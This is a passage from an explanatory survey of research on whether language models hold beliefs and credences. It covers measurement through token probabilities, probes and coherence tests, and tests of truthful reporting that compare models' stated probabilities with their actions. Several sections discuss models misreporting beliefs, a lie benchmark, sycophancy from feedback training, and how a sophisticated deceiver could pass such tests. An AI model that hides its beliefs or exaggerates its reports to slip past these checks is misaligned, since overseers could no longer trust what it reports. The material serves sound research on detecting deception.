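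The division works only if evasion is unrelated to belief. Suppose a model would say "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, but training to avoid contradicting people makes it replace half its "no" answers with evasive replies. The division then gives a credence of 0.75 instead of 0.60, although only the model's tendency to contradict people has changed. Forcing the model to answer "yes" or "no" would prevent evasion, but Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to, because it changes either the model or the prompt.

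Keeling and Street call the same formula the "normalised bridge principle" and reject it. Its rationale is that "yes" and "no" express attitudes towards the claim, while a stray token such as "triangle" doesn't. But "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" express attitudes too, so the rationale gives no reason to leave them out. Including them is also a problem, because nobody knows how to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number.

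Hofweber and colleagues leave hedges out because a model should say it is certain only when its credence is high, and one can't check this if the hedges have already helped to determine the credence. The reason is sound, but leaving hedges out can produce strange results. A model that replies "Probably" 90% of the time, "Yes" 9.9% of the time and "No" 0.1% of the time has a credence of 0.99 on their measure, although its usual reply expresses much less confidence.

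Another problem, which Keeling and Street point out, is that models can give different probabilities after two wordings of the same question, such as a plain question about whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and one that begins "Is it true that". Defining the model's credence by one wording is arbitrary, but without a fixed wording the model has several credences in the same claim.

### Which models should be coherent?

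The formula gives a number for any language model, but Hofweber and colleagues argue that only some models have beliefs for it to measure. They hold that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas someone can imagine being a head chef without making a mistake. The internal states of a base model are supposed to help predict text. The model may build a picture of the world to do this, but a false picture that predicts the text well is not defective, so by this standard none of the model's states are beliefs.

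Training on human feedback can change this if it rewards truthful answers, because truth then becomes part of what the internal states are for. Hofweber and colleagues think the same could hold for models that receive images from a camera, or for models whose developers selected the training text for its truth. They admit that human raters reward answers they believe are true, so the reward may not be tied closely enough to truth.

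They conclude that a base model is arational, like a toaster, but that standards of rationality apply to a model fine-tuned for truthfulness, which is irrational if it violates them. Such a model shouldn't believe both a claim and its negation, since one of them must be false. Its credences should also obey the laws of probability. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break these laws, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth whatever the facts are. For example, credences of 0.70 in heads and 0.45 in not-heads sum to 1.15. Their total squared error is 0.29 if the coin landed heads and 0.79 if it didn't. Credences of 0.625 and 0.375 would lower those errors to 0.28 and 0.78.

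The definition deliberately doesn't require a model to be as likely to assent to not-heads as to dissent from heads. If it did, a model could never have incoherent credences of this kind, so its coherence would not be evidence of how rational it was.

This account fits poorly with the evidence on calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models had the best-calibrated answer probabilities, but on this account base models have no beliefs. Fine-tuned models may have beliefs, but their training pushes them towards giving a single best guess. Suppose a fine-tuned model believes that three horses have chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of winning a race that one of them must win. If someone asks about each horse separately, "no" is the answer most likely to be right each time. A model that always gave its best guess would therefore count as having a credence of 0 in each horse. Those credences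 are incoherent because one of the horses must win, even though the belief behind the answers is coherent.

A fine-tuned model may also be inconsistent because it accurately learned inconsistent text in pretraining. Hofweber and colleagues say this makes it hard to tell irrationality from good learning in present models. In a companion study, they and a fifth researcher trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text to control the text's coherence. The model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the text was. The team read this as largely favourable to the idea that norms of rationality affect models, but training on log loss would produce the same match even if no such norms applied to the model.

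Other philosophers reject inferring what a model's states can be from its training goal. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare a model to people, who evolved under selection for reproduction but track the truth in some areas as a by-product. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that predicting tokens is all a model does because it was pretrained to do that.

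Hofweber and colleagues don't commit this fallacy, because they grant that a base model may represent the world. They disagree with Herrmann and Levinstein about whether a state must have truth as its purpose to be a belief, or whether it only has to track the truth and guide what the model does. The second condition is more useful for checking a model's reports. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, two models that no test could tell apart, trained on the same true text, could differ in whether they have beliefs, because one developer chose the text for its truth and the other chose true text by luck.

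### Standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set out the separate-state reading in detail. They look for a representation of truth, meaning an internal mark that labels a sentence as true or false, or gives it some level of confidence, and that the network uses to work out what to write. They propose four standards for calling such a representation a belief, and it can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

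Accuracy requires the representation to be right about most claims that the model should know. A belief is supposed to help explain why the model succeeds, and false beliefs rarely do. The standard applies only to settled questions whose answers the researchers know, which excludes claims about free will or next year's economy.

Coherence requires the representation to obey the laws of logic or probability and to give the same value to different wordings of a claim, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". The representation should also cover combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

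Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the representation work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a practical requirement. A model could track truth differently in every subject, but researchers would then have no way to learn what it believes about a new subject.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. In one of their examples, a model represents as true that umbrellas keep people dry, and it advises someone to take one in the rain. If researchers alter its activations to represent this fact as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

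The internal assessment that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma 3 partly meets the standard of use, since altering the activations changed the model's stated confidence. Their result doesn't show that the assessment is coherent across negations or that the same method would find it for other topics.

### What asking and probing can miss

An experimenter can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose which event will earn them a dollar if it happens. The experimenter can also pay people by a strictly proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither method works on a model, which can't receive the money and may not want it. This is a good objection to promising a reward in a prompt, but it doesn't apply to training a model on a proper score, because training changes the model whether or not it wants anything.

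They also hesitate to take answers at face value, because they say training on human feedback makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. Hofweber and colleagues see the same training as a source of a model's aim to be truthful. Both descriptions can be accurate, depending on what the raters rewarded.

The alternative is a probe, a small separate model that uses the network's activations to classify the sentence being processed as true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on labelled true and false sentences and reported high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the sentences included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they tested the probes on negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had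 learned to detect something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

Adding negations to the training data removes one such coincidence, but others are harder to remove. Researchers can label only claims whose truth is well established, and nearly all of those are also widely accepted and easy to verify online. A probe that detected "true and easy to verify" would score well on these claims but fail on disputed questions, where a truth probe would be most useful.

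A probe by Burns and colleagues (2022) uses no labels and instead looks for a feature that is consistent across a sentence and its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile too, and argue that coherence is too weak a requirement to pick out belief. Suppose a network represents a 90% probability that a claim is true and a 60% probability that it is true and easy to verify. The probability that it is false or hard to verify is then 40%. The 60% and the 40% meet the coherence requirement because they sum to one, but the model's credence in the claim is 90%.

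Finding information in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it, as Millière and Buckner stress. In one experiment they describe, researchers showed use by erasing information about whether a noun was singular or plural, which made the model worse at choosing the right verb form. Comparable tests are harder for belief because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model trying to inform and a model trying to deceive would both benefit from true beliefs but would use them to write opposite things.

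### Can present techniques reveal a credence?

Keeling and Street assess the three techniques that researchers use most. They judge a model's confidence, when stated in words, to be unreliable because the number is sampled. This objection applies only to single replies. They accept that one could plausibly infer a credence of around 95% if a model replies a hundred times and nearly all the numbers lie between 93% and 97%.

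They are more hopeful about estimating credence from how often a model gives the same answer. Sampling from the model's unaltered distribution would avoid distorting the estimate, but they find no explanation of why a model's credence should show in the frequencies of its answers. The missing explanation is a more serious problem given Wagner and Abend's argument about best guesses, by which a model with 60% credence in an answer might give that answer every time.

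Keeling and Street conclude that it is at best unclear how to infer a credence from output probabilities, because they are probabilities of tokens, not of the claims that credences are about. Their objections to the Yes-No formula, which are part of this argument, show that no simple rule makes output probabilities and credences equal by definition. Output probabilities could still carry information about belief, and a researcher with another measure of belief could test how well the formula predicts it.

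*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence from the numbers that researchers can compute. It defines confidence as the model's credence that an answer is correct, counting all wordings with the same meaning as one answer. It treats the computed numbers as estimates of that credence and checks whether they fit any coherent set of credences. If they don't, either the model is incoherent or the estimates are bad.

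### Evidence that models have beliefs

Keeling and Street think the best argument that models have credences is that credences would explain what models can do. For example, a model that finds its way through a simulated environment using text commands, and then describes the layout, may have degrees of confidence about where things are. But it may instead be relying on statistical patterns in language. The success of probes shows that networks contain information about truth, though this information needn't take the form of belief. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true claims, a probe could predict truth from them. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), which Keeling and Street later wrote with two other philosophers, examines arguments that aim to debunk the idea that models have minds.

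Newer studies mostly look at behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, counts a model as having a belief when its answers to related questions are consistent, and reports that larger models pass this check more often. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* starts from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. It reports that a single inferred number predicted the most capable models' answers and decisions well, but weaker models' answers and decisions much less well.

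Keeling and Street would not think this settles their question. They take researchers to mean states that cause behaviour, as human credences do, and a number can predict behaviour without causing it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* concedes that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that models have beliefs. Its statistical model also assumes that the probability a model states equals its belief on average. This sets the scale of the inferred number, so the number can't be used to check whether a model consistently states probabilities higher than it believes.

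Experimental studies differ in how far they follow Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) adopts their view that a single verbal report isn't enough to establish a belief, and cites a 2025 finding by Freedman and Toni that models' reported credences break basic laws of probability. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) set out to measure what models believed about subjective questions before they debated them. Since such questions have no agreed answers, the study dropped the accuracy standard and relied on coherence and consistency. This was probably unavoidable, but Herrmann and Levinstein consider those two standards too weak on their own.

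*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence among models' beliefs, but argues that approximate coherence is enough for the formal theory to be useful. It also distinguishes how strong a belief is from how stable it is within a wider set of beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues link the two, saying that a stronger belief is harder to give up. If a belief can be strong without being stable, a high probability of "yes" doesn't guarantee that the model would keep its answer if the context changed.

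A model might also have many beliefs about the same claim. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) describes a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, rather than one coherent view. If 70% of the mixture is certain of heads and 30% is certain of tails, the model's 0.70 probability for heads is the chance of drawing a view that favours heads, and no view in the mixture is 70% sure.

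Reasoning can also lead a model to different views of the same case. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports an experiment in which Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about the same case several times and were asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A report can therefore be truthful about what the model concluded in one run but a poor guide to what it would say in another.

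### Which reading do semantic proxies need?

The semantic proxy can be inaccurate even on the output reading, which defines credence by adding up the probabilities of every way of assenting. Using only the probability of the word "yes" is therefore a semantic proxy. In the coin example, it gives a credence of 0.70 instead of 0.74, even though the definition leaves no room for an untruthful report.

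The output reading guarantees that a report matches the model's belief only for the question that defines the credence. Suppose the model in the table says "heads" 80% of the time when someone asks how the coin landed. Its credence is 0.74 by definition, so it would be a mistake to read the 0.80 as its belief. If we instead defined belief as the frequency of open answers, the 0.74 would be wrong. Most methods that rely on semantic proxies score open answers, so the guarantee from Hofweber and colleagues' definition doesn't cover them.

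Some methods, such as semantic entropy and Dixon's correction, work without any account of belief. But a method meant to show what a model thinks is true, or whether the model is hiding it, has to treat belief as a state separate from the output. Qiu and colleagues' peer prediction is an example. If the expert's prior were the probability it outputs, its first report would be honest by definition and there would be no need to reward honesty. They worry that a powerful expert might misreport, which makes sense only if the expert has a prior that can differ from its output.

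Hofweber and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own definition, which they describe as a measure of "revealed belief". They say it won't work for a model that can lie, because lying means asserting something contrary to what one believes. To detect a lie, a researcher needs evidence of the belief that doesn't come from the answer.

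## How can truthful reporting be tested?

A model's decisions can provide evidence about its beliefs beyond its answers. Suppose the forecaster who sees the radar but announces a 30% chance of rain every day carries an umbrella only on the 20 days in 100 when the radar shows a 90% chance. Rain falls on 90% of the umbrella days and 15% of the others. The announcements are calibrated, but anyone who watches the umbrella can tell that the forecaster has information that the announcements leave out.

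*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proposes a test of truthful reporting. If a report contains all of a model's information about an outcome, then among cases with the same report, the model's actions should not help predict the outcome. Researchers can check this without knowing the model's beliefs or preferences.

### Actions that carry extra information

The agent in the paper sees evidence $x$ about an unknown state $\theta$, such as whether a patient has a disease, and forms a belief $P_S(\theta\mid x)$. It then gives each action $a$ a probability $q_a$ so as to maximise

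$$\sum_a q_a \sum_\theta P_S(\theta\mid x)\,u(a,\theta) \;-\; C(q).$$

Here $u(a,\theta)$ is the value the agent places on an action in a given state. The penalty $C$ allows for random or habitual choices, so the agent only has to be nearly rational. Proposition 1 is that for every agent of this kind,

$$a \perp \theta \mid P_S(\theta\mid x),$$

which means that once we know the belief, the action and the state are independent. The reason is that the evidence enters the formula only through the belief. Two patients about whom the agent has the same belief therefore face the same action probabilities, even if only one of them is ill. So if actions still help to predict the outcome after we take account of a reported probability, no agent of this kind could hold that probability as its belief, whatever it values.

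The test measures truthful reporting rather than calibration, so an agent that misreads every scan still passes if it reports its mistaken beliefs and acts on them. The test also avoids the semantic proxy, because the model writes its report as a number and chooses its action from a short list.

We can measure the size of a violation by how much knowing the action improves a prediction of the outcome. In the umbrella example, someone who knows only the announcements predicts 0.30 every day and has an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who also sees whether there is an umbrella predicts 0.90 or 0.15 accordingly, and the error falls to 0.12, a reduction of 43%.

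The researchers tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout. Of the four diagnosis tasks, two used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's statistical models of fever and crying in children. For each of 200 cases per task, each model stated the probability of the condition and, in a separate context, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

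| Model | Average reduction in squared error from adding the action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

A direct statistical test rejected independence in all 16 combinations of model and task, but the violations averaged 16.3% for heart disease and only 2.1% for fever. For diabetes, nearly all of the effect came from Llama. Recalibrating the stated probabilities, which can't add information to them, didn't restore independence.

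### What failing and passing can mean

A model can fail this test without hiding anything. Suppose it believes that two patients have risks of 62% and 68%, writes 65% for both, and diagnoses the second more readily. Its decisions then reveal a difference in risk that its reports lost through rounding. Using separate contexts for the report and the decision can have the same effect, because the model may reason afresh and reach a different belief in each. A model's decisions may also depend directly on the evidence. If it follows a rule to diagnose older patients more readily, and older patients are ill more often, its decisions will predict illness beyond what its reports predict. The paper treats this as part of the model's belief, on the grounds that no outside observer could tell the difference.

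Passing the test doesn't prove truthfulness either. The paper's counterexample is an agent that chooses its action at random and reports a random number between 0 and 1. Because its actions carry no information about the outcome, they add none to its reports, so the agent passes even though its reports express no belief.

A further test therefore checks whether actions change with the reported probability. If $d_a = u(a,1)-u(a,0)$ is how much more the agent values action $a$ when the patient is ill than when the patient is well, then for any two reports $p < p'$,

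$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \;\le\; \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a.$$

Suppose $d$ is 0 for ruling the disease out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. If a model's choices at a reported 20% are split 70/20/10 between these actions, the sum of each action's share times its $d$ is 0.20. If they are split 20/30/50 at a reported 60%, the sum is 0.65, so it rises with the reported probability, as the condition requires. The test doesn't need $d$ in advance, because it searches for any values that make the sum rise. The sum rose clearly in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others the interval for the smallest rise reached zero, and Llama's choices on fever violated the condition slightly.

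Proposition 5 shows that such data can test only independence and this monotonic pattern. If both hold, some nearly rational agent that believes the reported probabilities would behave the same way. Even the random agent meets the weak form of the condition, because its pattern of choices never changes and so never moves in the wrong direction, which means that only a clear rise is evidence that the reported belief guides action.

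The tests also can't detect exaggeration that preserves the order of the reports. Suppose a model believes that three groups of patients have risks of 20%, 40% and 60% but always states 40%, 70% and 90%. Each stated number identifies one belief, so the model's actions add no information beyond its reports, and it is still more likely to diagnose when it states a higher risk. A model that starts to diagnose at a stated 70% could be truthful and cautious, or it could believe 40% and be less cautious. We can't tell which without knowing its values. The paper acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass the tests.

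The researchers also told the models that their score would depend on squared error, a strictly proper scoring rule. The stated probabilities of GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed about as much as they did between repeats of the same prompt, while Llama's changed considerably more. Stability is weak evidence of honesty here, since the instruction shouldn't affect the answers of a model that doesn't optimize for its score.

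### One belief behind many decisions

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* infers a model's beliefs from its decisions. The researchers took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, identifying the enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They obtained 16 responses to each case from nine models. Three were reports of likelihood, including a number, and the other 13 were decisions.

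Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. One prompt told the model to act if the probability was at least 20%. Another described missing a case as four times as costly as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet that gained four points or lost one. An agent that maximises its expected score should act above 20% in all three. The statistical model gives each case one latent number $z$ between 0 and 1, and the probability of acting on prompt $j$ depends on it through

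$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)}{\Pr(a_j=0\mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

The researchers inferred each case's latent number $z$ from the reports and used it to predict the decisions, then inferred it from the decisions and predicted the reports. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Giving each case two latent numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions, which supports the idea of a single belief.

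They then measured how much of this predictive power a single stated probability could recover. For example, if all the other responses ranked pairs correctly 90% of the time and the stated probability alone did so 87% of the time, it would recover 37 of the 40 points above chance, or about 93%. The measured share was over 90% for the best models and lower for weak ones. Capable models' stated probabilities therefore contain most of the information that guides their decisions. Once the researchers conditioned on the belief inferred from all the responses, decisions added little information about the true outcome, with violations below 5% in relative terms for highly capable models.

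Instructed thresholds let us check whether a model acts at the right probability, which the earlier tests could not do. A model acts half the time when the two terms on the right of the formula cancel. With $\alpha_j = 1$ and $\beta_j = 2$, this happens at $z = 0.38$, so if the prompt set the threshold at 20%, the model requires a higher probability than instructed. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were closer to the instructed ones than those of the smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in terms of costs.

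Because the scale of $z$ comes from the stated probabilities, a mismatch between a model's threshold and its instructions can come from the decision or from the report. A model that believed 20%, stated 40% and followed its instructions perfectly would seem to have a threshold of 40% instead of 20%. But this exaggeration would shift the threshold equally in all three framings, so differences between framings must come at least partly from how the model decides. A match between thresholds and instructions, which the strongest model nearly achieves, is some evidence that the model's stated probabilities are on the same scale as its beliefs. An exaggerated report could produce that match only if the model also misapplied its instructions by just enough to cancel the exaggeration.

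### Token probabilities and the decision to abstain

Both papers test probabilities that models state, although Proposition 1 would apply equally to a token probability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing token probabilities against actions. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, to answer 1,000 factual questions with four numbered options, and recorded the token probability of the chosen number. In a separate run, each model saw its answer again and rated its confidence in words. The researchers then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain.

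The token probabilities predicted when models would abstain. Adding stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models, though it was worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Each option had only one token, so grouping synonyms couldn't have supplied the missing information. If confidence guides abstention, the token probability is an incomplete report of it. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures partly reflect a richer internal state.

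This result shows that another measure helps to predict the action. A failure of Proposition 1 would mean that the action helps to predict the outcome, which this result does not show. The stated confidence might have reflected how cautious the model was about a type of question, which would affect abstention but give no further information about the answer.

The researchers also changed Gemma's activations along a direction meant to represent confidence. Gemma abstained less often when they raised confidence and more often when they lowered it. They had found the direction by comparing questions where the best answer was much more probable than the abstain option with questions where the gap was small. The direction may therefore have represented a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer, which weakens the conclusion that changing confidence caused the change in abstention.

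### Do the probabilities fit together?

Coherence tests use several reports about related claims and need no actions or known outcomes. The probabilities of heads and not-heads, for example, must sum to 1. But incoherence can come from the belief or from the report, as these invented numbers illustrate:

| Belief in heads and not-heads | Report | Coherent report? | Truthful report? |
|---|---|---|---|
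| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.70 and 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.70 and 0.45 | 0.70 and 0.45 | No | Yes |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.60 and 0.20 | No | No |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.90 and 0.10 | Yes | No |

If a model's report is incoherent, then its beliefs are incoherent, its report is untruthful, or both. Either failure is still possible when the report is coherent.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared two kinds of report from Qwen3.8-27B: the probability of "yes" as its first token and the probabilities it wrote out. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. One set was about whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the other was about the findings of medical studies. For each label, the researchers asked the model whether the label was correct and, separately, whether it was not correct.

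The sum of the token probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and the sum of the stated probabilities by 0.122. The average sum was 0.74 for the token probabilities and 1.05 for the stated ones. For the label "entailment", the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.11 when asked whether the label applied and 0.42 when asked whether it didn't. In 196 of 480 pairs, it favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation.

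The two reports can't both equal the belief, so at least some of the failure lies in the reporting. Li and colleagues likewise attribute part of the incoherence to the way the probability is read out. Probability going to other wordings of "yes" and "no" can't explain much of it. Those two words together usually held about 97% of the probability before renormalising, and excluding pairs of questions in which they held less than 80% on either question made almost no difference. The wording of the question may matter more. With three labels, "not X" means the same as "either Y or Z", but replacing the first with the second changed the token probability by 0.106 on average. The study had no ordinary paraphrases to compare this with.

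A model can also pass one coherence test and fail another. In the same study, Jev, a commercial model trained to give probabilities for fixed questions, missed the negation rule by only 0.064, but when it was asked about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities summed to 1.14 instead of 1. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, but in 29% of English test cases it reversed the order of probabilities that should have risen or fallen steadily with a "dose".

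The diagnosis study tested whether models' probabilities follow the law of iterated expectations, under which a probability must equal the average of what it would become after learning something new. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of heart disease at 30% and the chance that the next test will be abnormal at 40%. It puts the risk of disease at 60% if the test is abnormal and 20% if it is normal. The average is $0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.2=0.36$, not 0.30, so these probabilities are inconsistent. Most models were considerably less consistent than a statistical model trained on the real frequencies. Models that did well on the tests of actions didn't necessarily do well here, so a probability can predict a model's actions well without being consistent with its other probabilities.

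### Recovering coherent probabilities from inside a model

If a model's reports are incoherent but its internal state is not, researchers may be able to recover better probabilities from that state. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried this in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, using questions about dice because they could calculate the true probabilities. On the test questions, the sum of the probabilities that Gemma 2 9B stated for an event and its complement differed from 1 by 0.137 on average.

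The researchers took the model's embedding of each question, a long list of numbers from its final layer, and trained a separate network to compress it into ten numbers. The network had to reconstruct the original embedding from these ten. When the researchers reversed the sign of one particular number, it also had to produce the embedding of the complementary question. They interpreted that number, $z$, as log-odds and converted it into a probability. Since

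$$\frac{e^{z}}{1+e^{z}}+\frac{e^{-z}}{1+e^{-z}}=1,$$

two complementary questions whose values of $z$ are exact opposites get coherent probabilities. The training never used the true probabilities or the ones the model stated.

The average error fell to 0.038, but this doesn't show that the researchers found the belief behind the reports. The method was designed to produce coherence, because they built the sign reversal into it. Dividing each pair of stated probabilities by its sum gave results that were at least as coherent. The recovered probabilities were also no more accurate than the stated ones, with correlations to the true values of 0.733 and 0.729.

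The result shows that the embeddings contain information related to the probability of the event. But Zhu and colleagues didn't alter the activations to test whether the model uses that information. They left such experiments to future work.

### Predictable changes of mind

A related group of tests looks at how probabilities change. If someone expects to be more confident tomorrow than they are today, they should already be more confident today. So the average change that a Bayesian reasoner expects in its own belief is zero, which is called the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested it by fitting the line

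$$b_{\text{later}}-b_{\text{earlier}} = \beta_0+\beta_1 b_{\text{earlier}}+\varepsilon.$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. If the slope is 0.10, the change in a belief that starts at 0.80 is on average 0.05 higher than the change in one that starts at 0.30. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean.

The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, disputed opinions and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. Prompts that encouraged critical thinking lowered the overall average only slightly.

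He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each piece of reasoning and rate how strongly the text supported the claim. They didn't use token probabilities or the models' stated confidence scores because they consider neither a reliable reflection of belief. Ratings by other models and two people correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88. This method avoids any assumption about token probabilities, but the score measures what the text expresses. If a model believes a claim with 90% confidence throughout but starts with a cautious sentence and ends with a firm one, the rating will rise even though the belief hasn't changed.

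A Bayesian reasoner can also have a positive score if its starting beliefs are too cautious. If claims it considers 70% likely are true 90% of the time, good evidence will usually raise its confidence. This explanation is less plausible in forecasting, because higher scores went with less accurate predictions. The researchers didn't establish such a link for decisions about papers.

The same property can be tested on output probabilities. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) compares what a model predicts for the next item in a sequence with what it predicts for a later one:

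$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n}).$$

Suppose a model sees ten tosses of a bent coin and gives the next toss a 70% chance of heads. If it then generates nine more tosses itself and predicts the one after them, its average predicted chance of heads over many such continuations should still be 70%, because tosses it made up are not evidence about the coin. A paper by He and colleagues cites work on this test as refuting the claim that models learn from examples in a prompt in a Bayesian way.

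Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used the probabilities of whole strings in base models. In one example, they measured how much the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" changed the odds between Jane Austen and William Shakespeare as the writer's favourite author. Bayes' theorem says that the log-odds should change by

$$\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},$$

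where $x$ is the evidence and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two authors. The researchers estimated this quantity from the same model by putting the author first and measuring the probability of the evidence.

Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the expected and actual changes ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and it generally rose with model size. But all the models changed their odds too little. For Llama 3.1 8B, the actual change was about 46% of the expected one, so evidence that should have moved an even chance to 80% would have moved it only to about 65%.

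This test depends heavily on the semantic proxy, which uses the probability of one string as the probability of its meaning. Writers can express the same meaning with either the author or the preference first, and they may favour one order for Austen and the other for Shakespeare. A model that reproduced human text perfectly would then break the rule even if every writer were a perfect Bayesian. Incoherence can therefore come from the belief, the report or the proxy. Imran and colleagues say it is unclear whether these string probabilities are a good proxy for the beliefs that guide action.

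### Truthful reports that leave out what others need

A probability can be correct and truthfully reported but still omit information that someone else needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of two agents checking an order. One knows which of two equally common connectors the customer ordered, and the other knows which one was delivered. Each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that they match, whichever connector it has seen. Together the agents have enough information to determine whether the connectors match, but nobody could determine this from their reports alone.

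The loss is the difference between the uncertainty that remains after seeing all the reports and the uncertainty that remains after seeing all the evidence:

$$\Delta_P = H(Y\mid \text{reports}) - H(Y\mid \text{evidence}).$$

For the connectors this is $\log 2 - 0$, or 0.69. In the experiments, the orders also specified capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model given the specifications themselves answered all 60 correctly. Both Qwen models in the study reported their individual probabilities exactly, so neither poor calibration nor dishonesty caused the 16 errors.

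Agents' reported probabilities are enough to calculate the probability that their combined evidence supports when their evidence is independent given the outcome. Suppose a machine has an even chance of being faulty, and two sensors that are each right 70% of the time both indicate a fault. Each reading alone supports a probability of 0.70, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the odds gives 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.84, which is what someone who saw both readings would calculate.

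Either agent in the connector example would pass the conditional-independence test on its own. Even if its actions revealed which connector it had seen, that wouldn't help predict whether the two match. The test can show that a report leaves out information the agent has that predicts the outcome by itself, but not information that predicts the outcome only when combined with what another agent knows.
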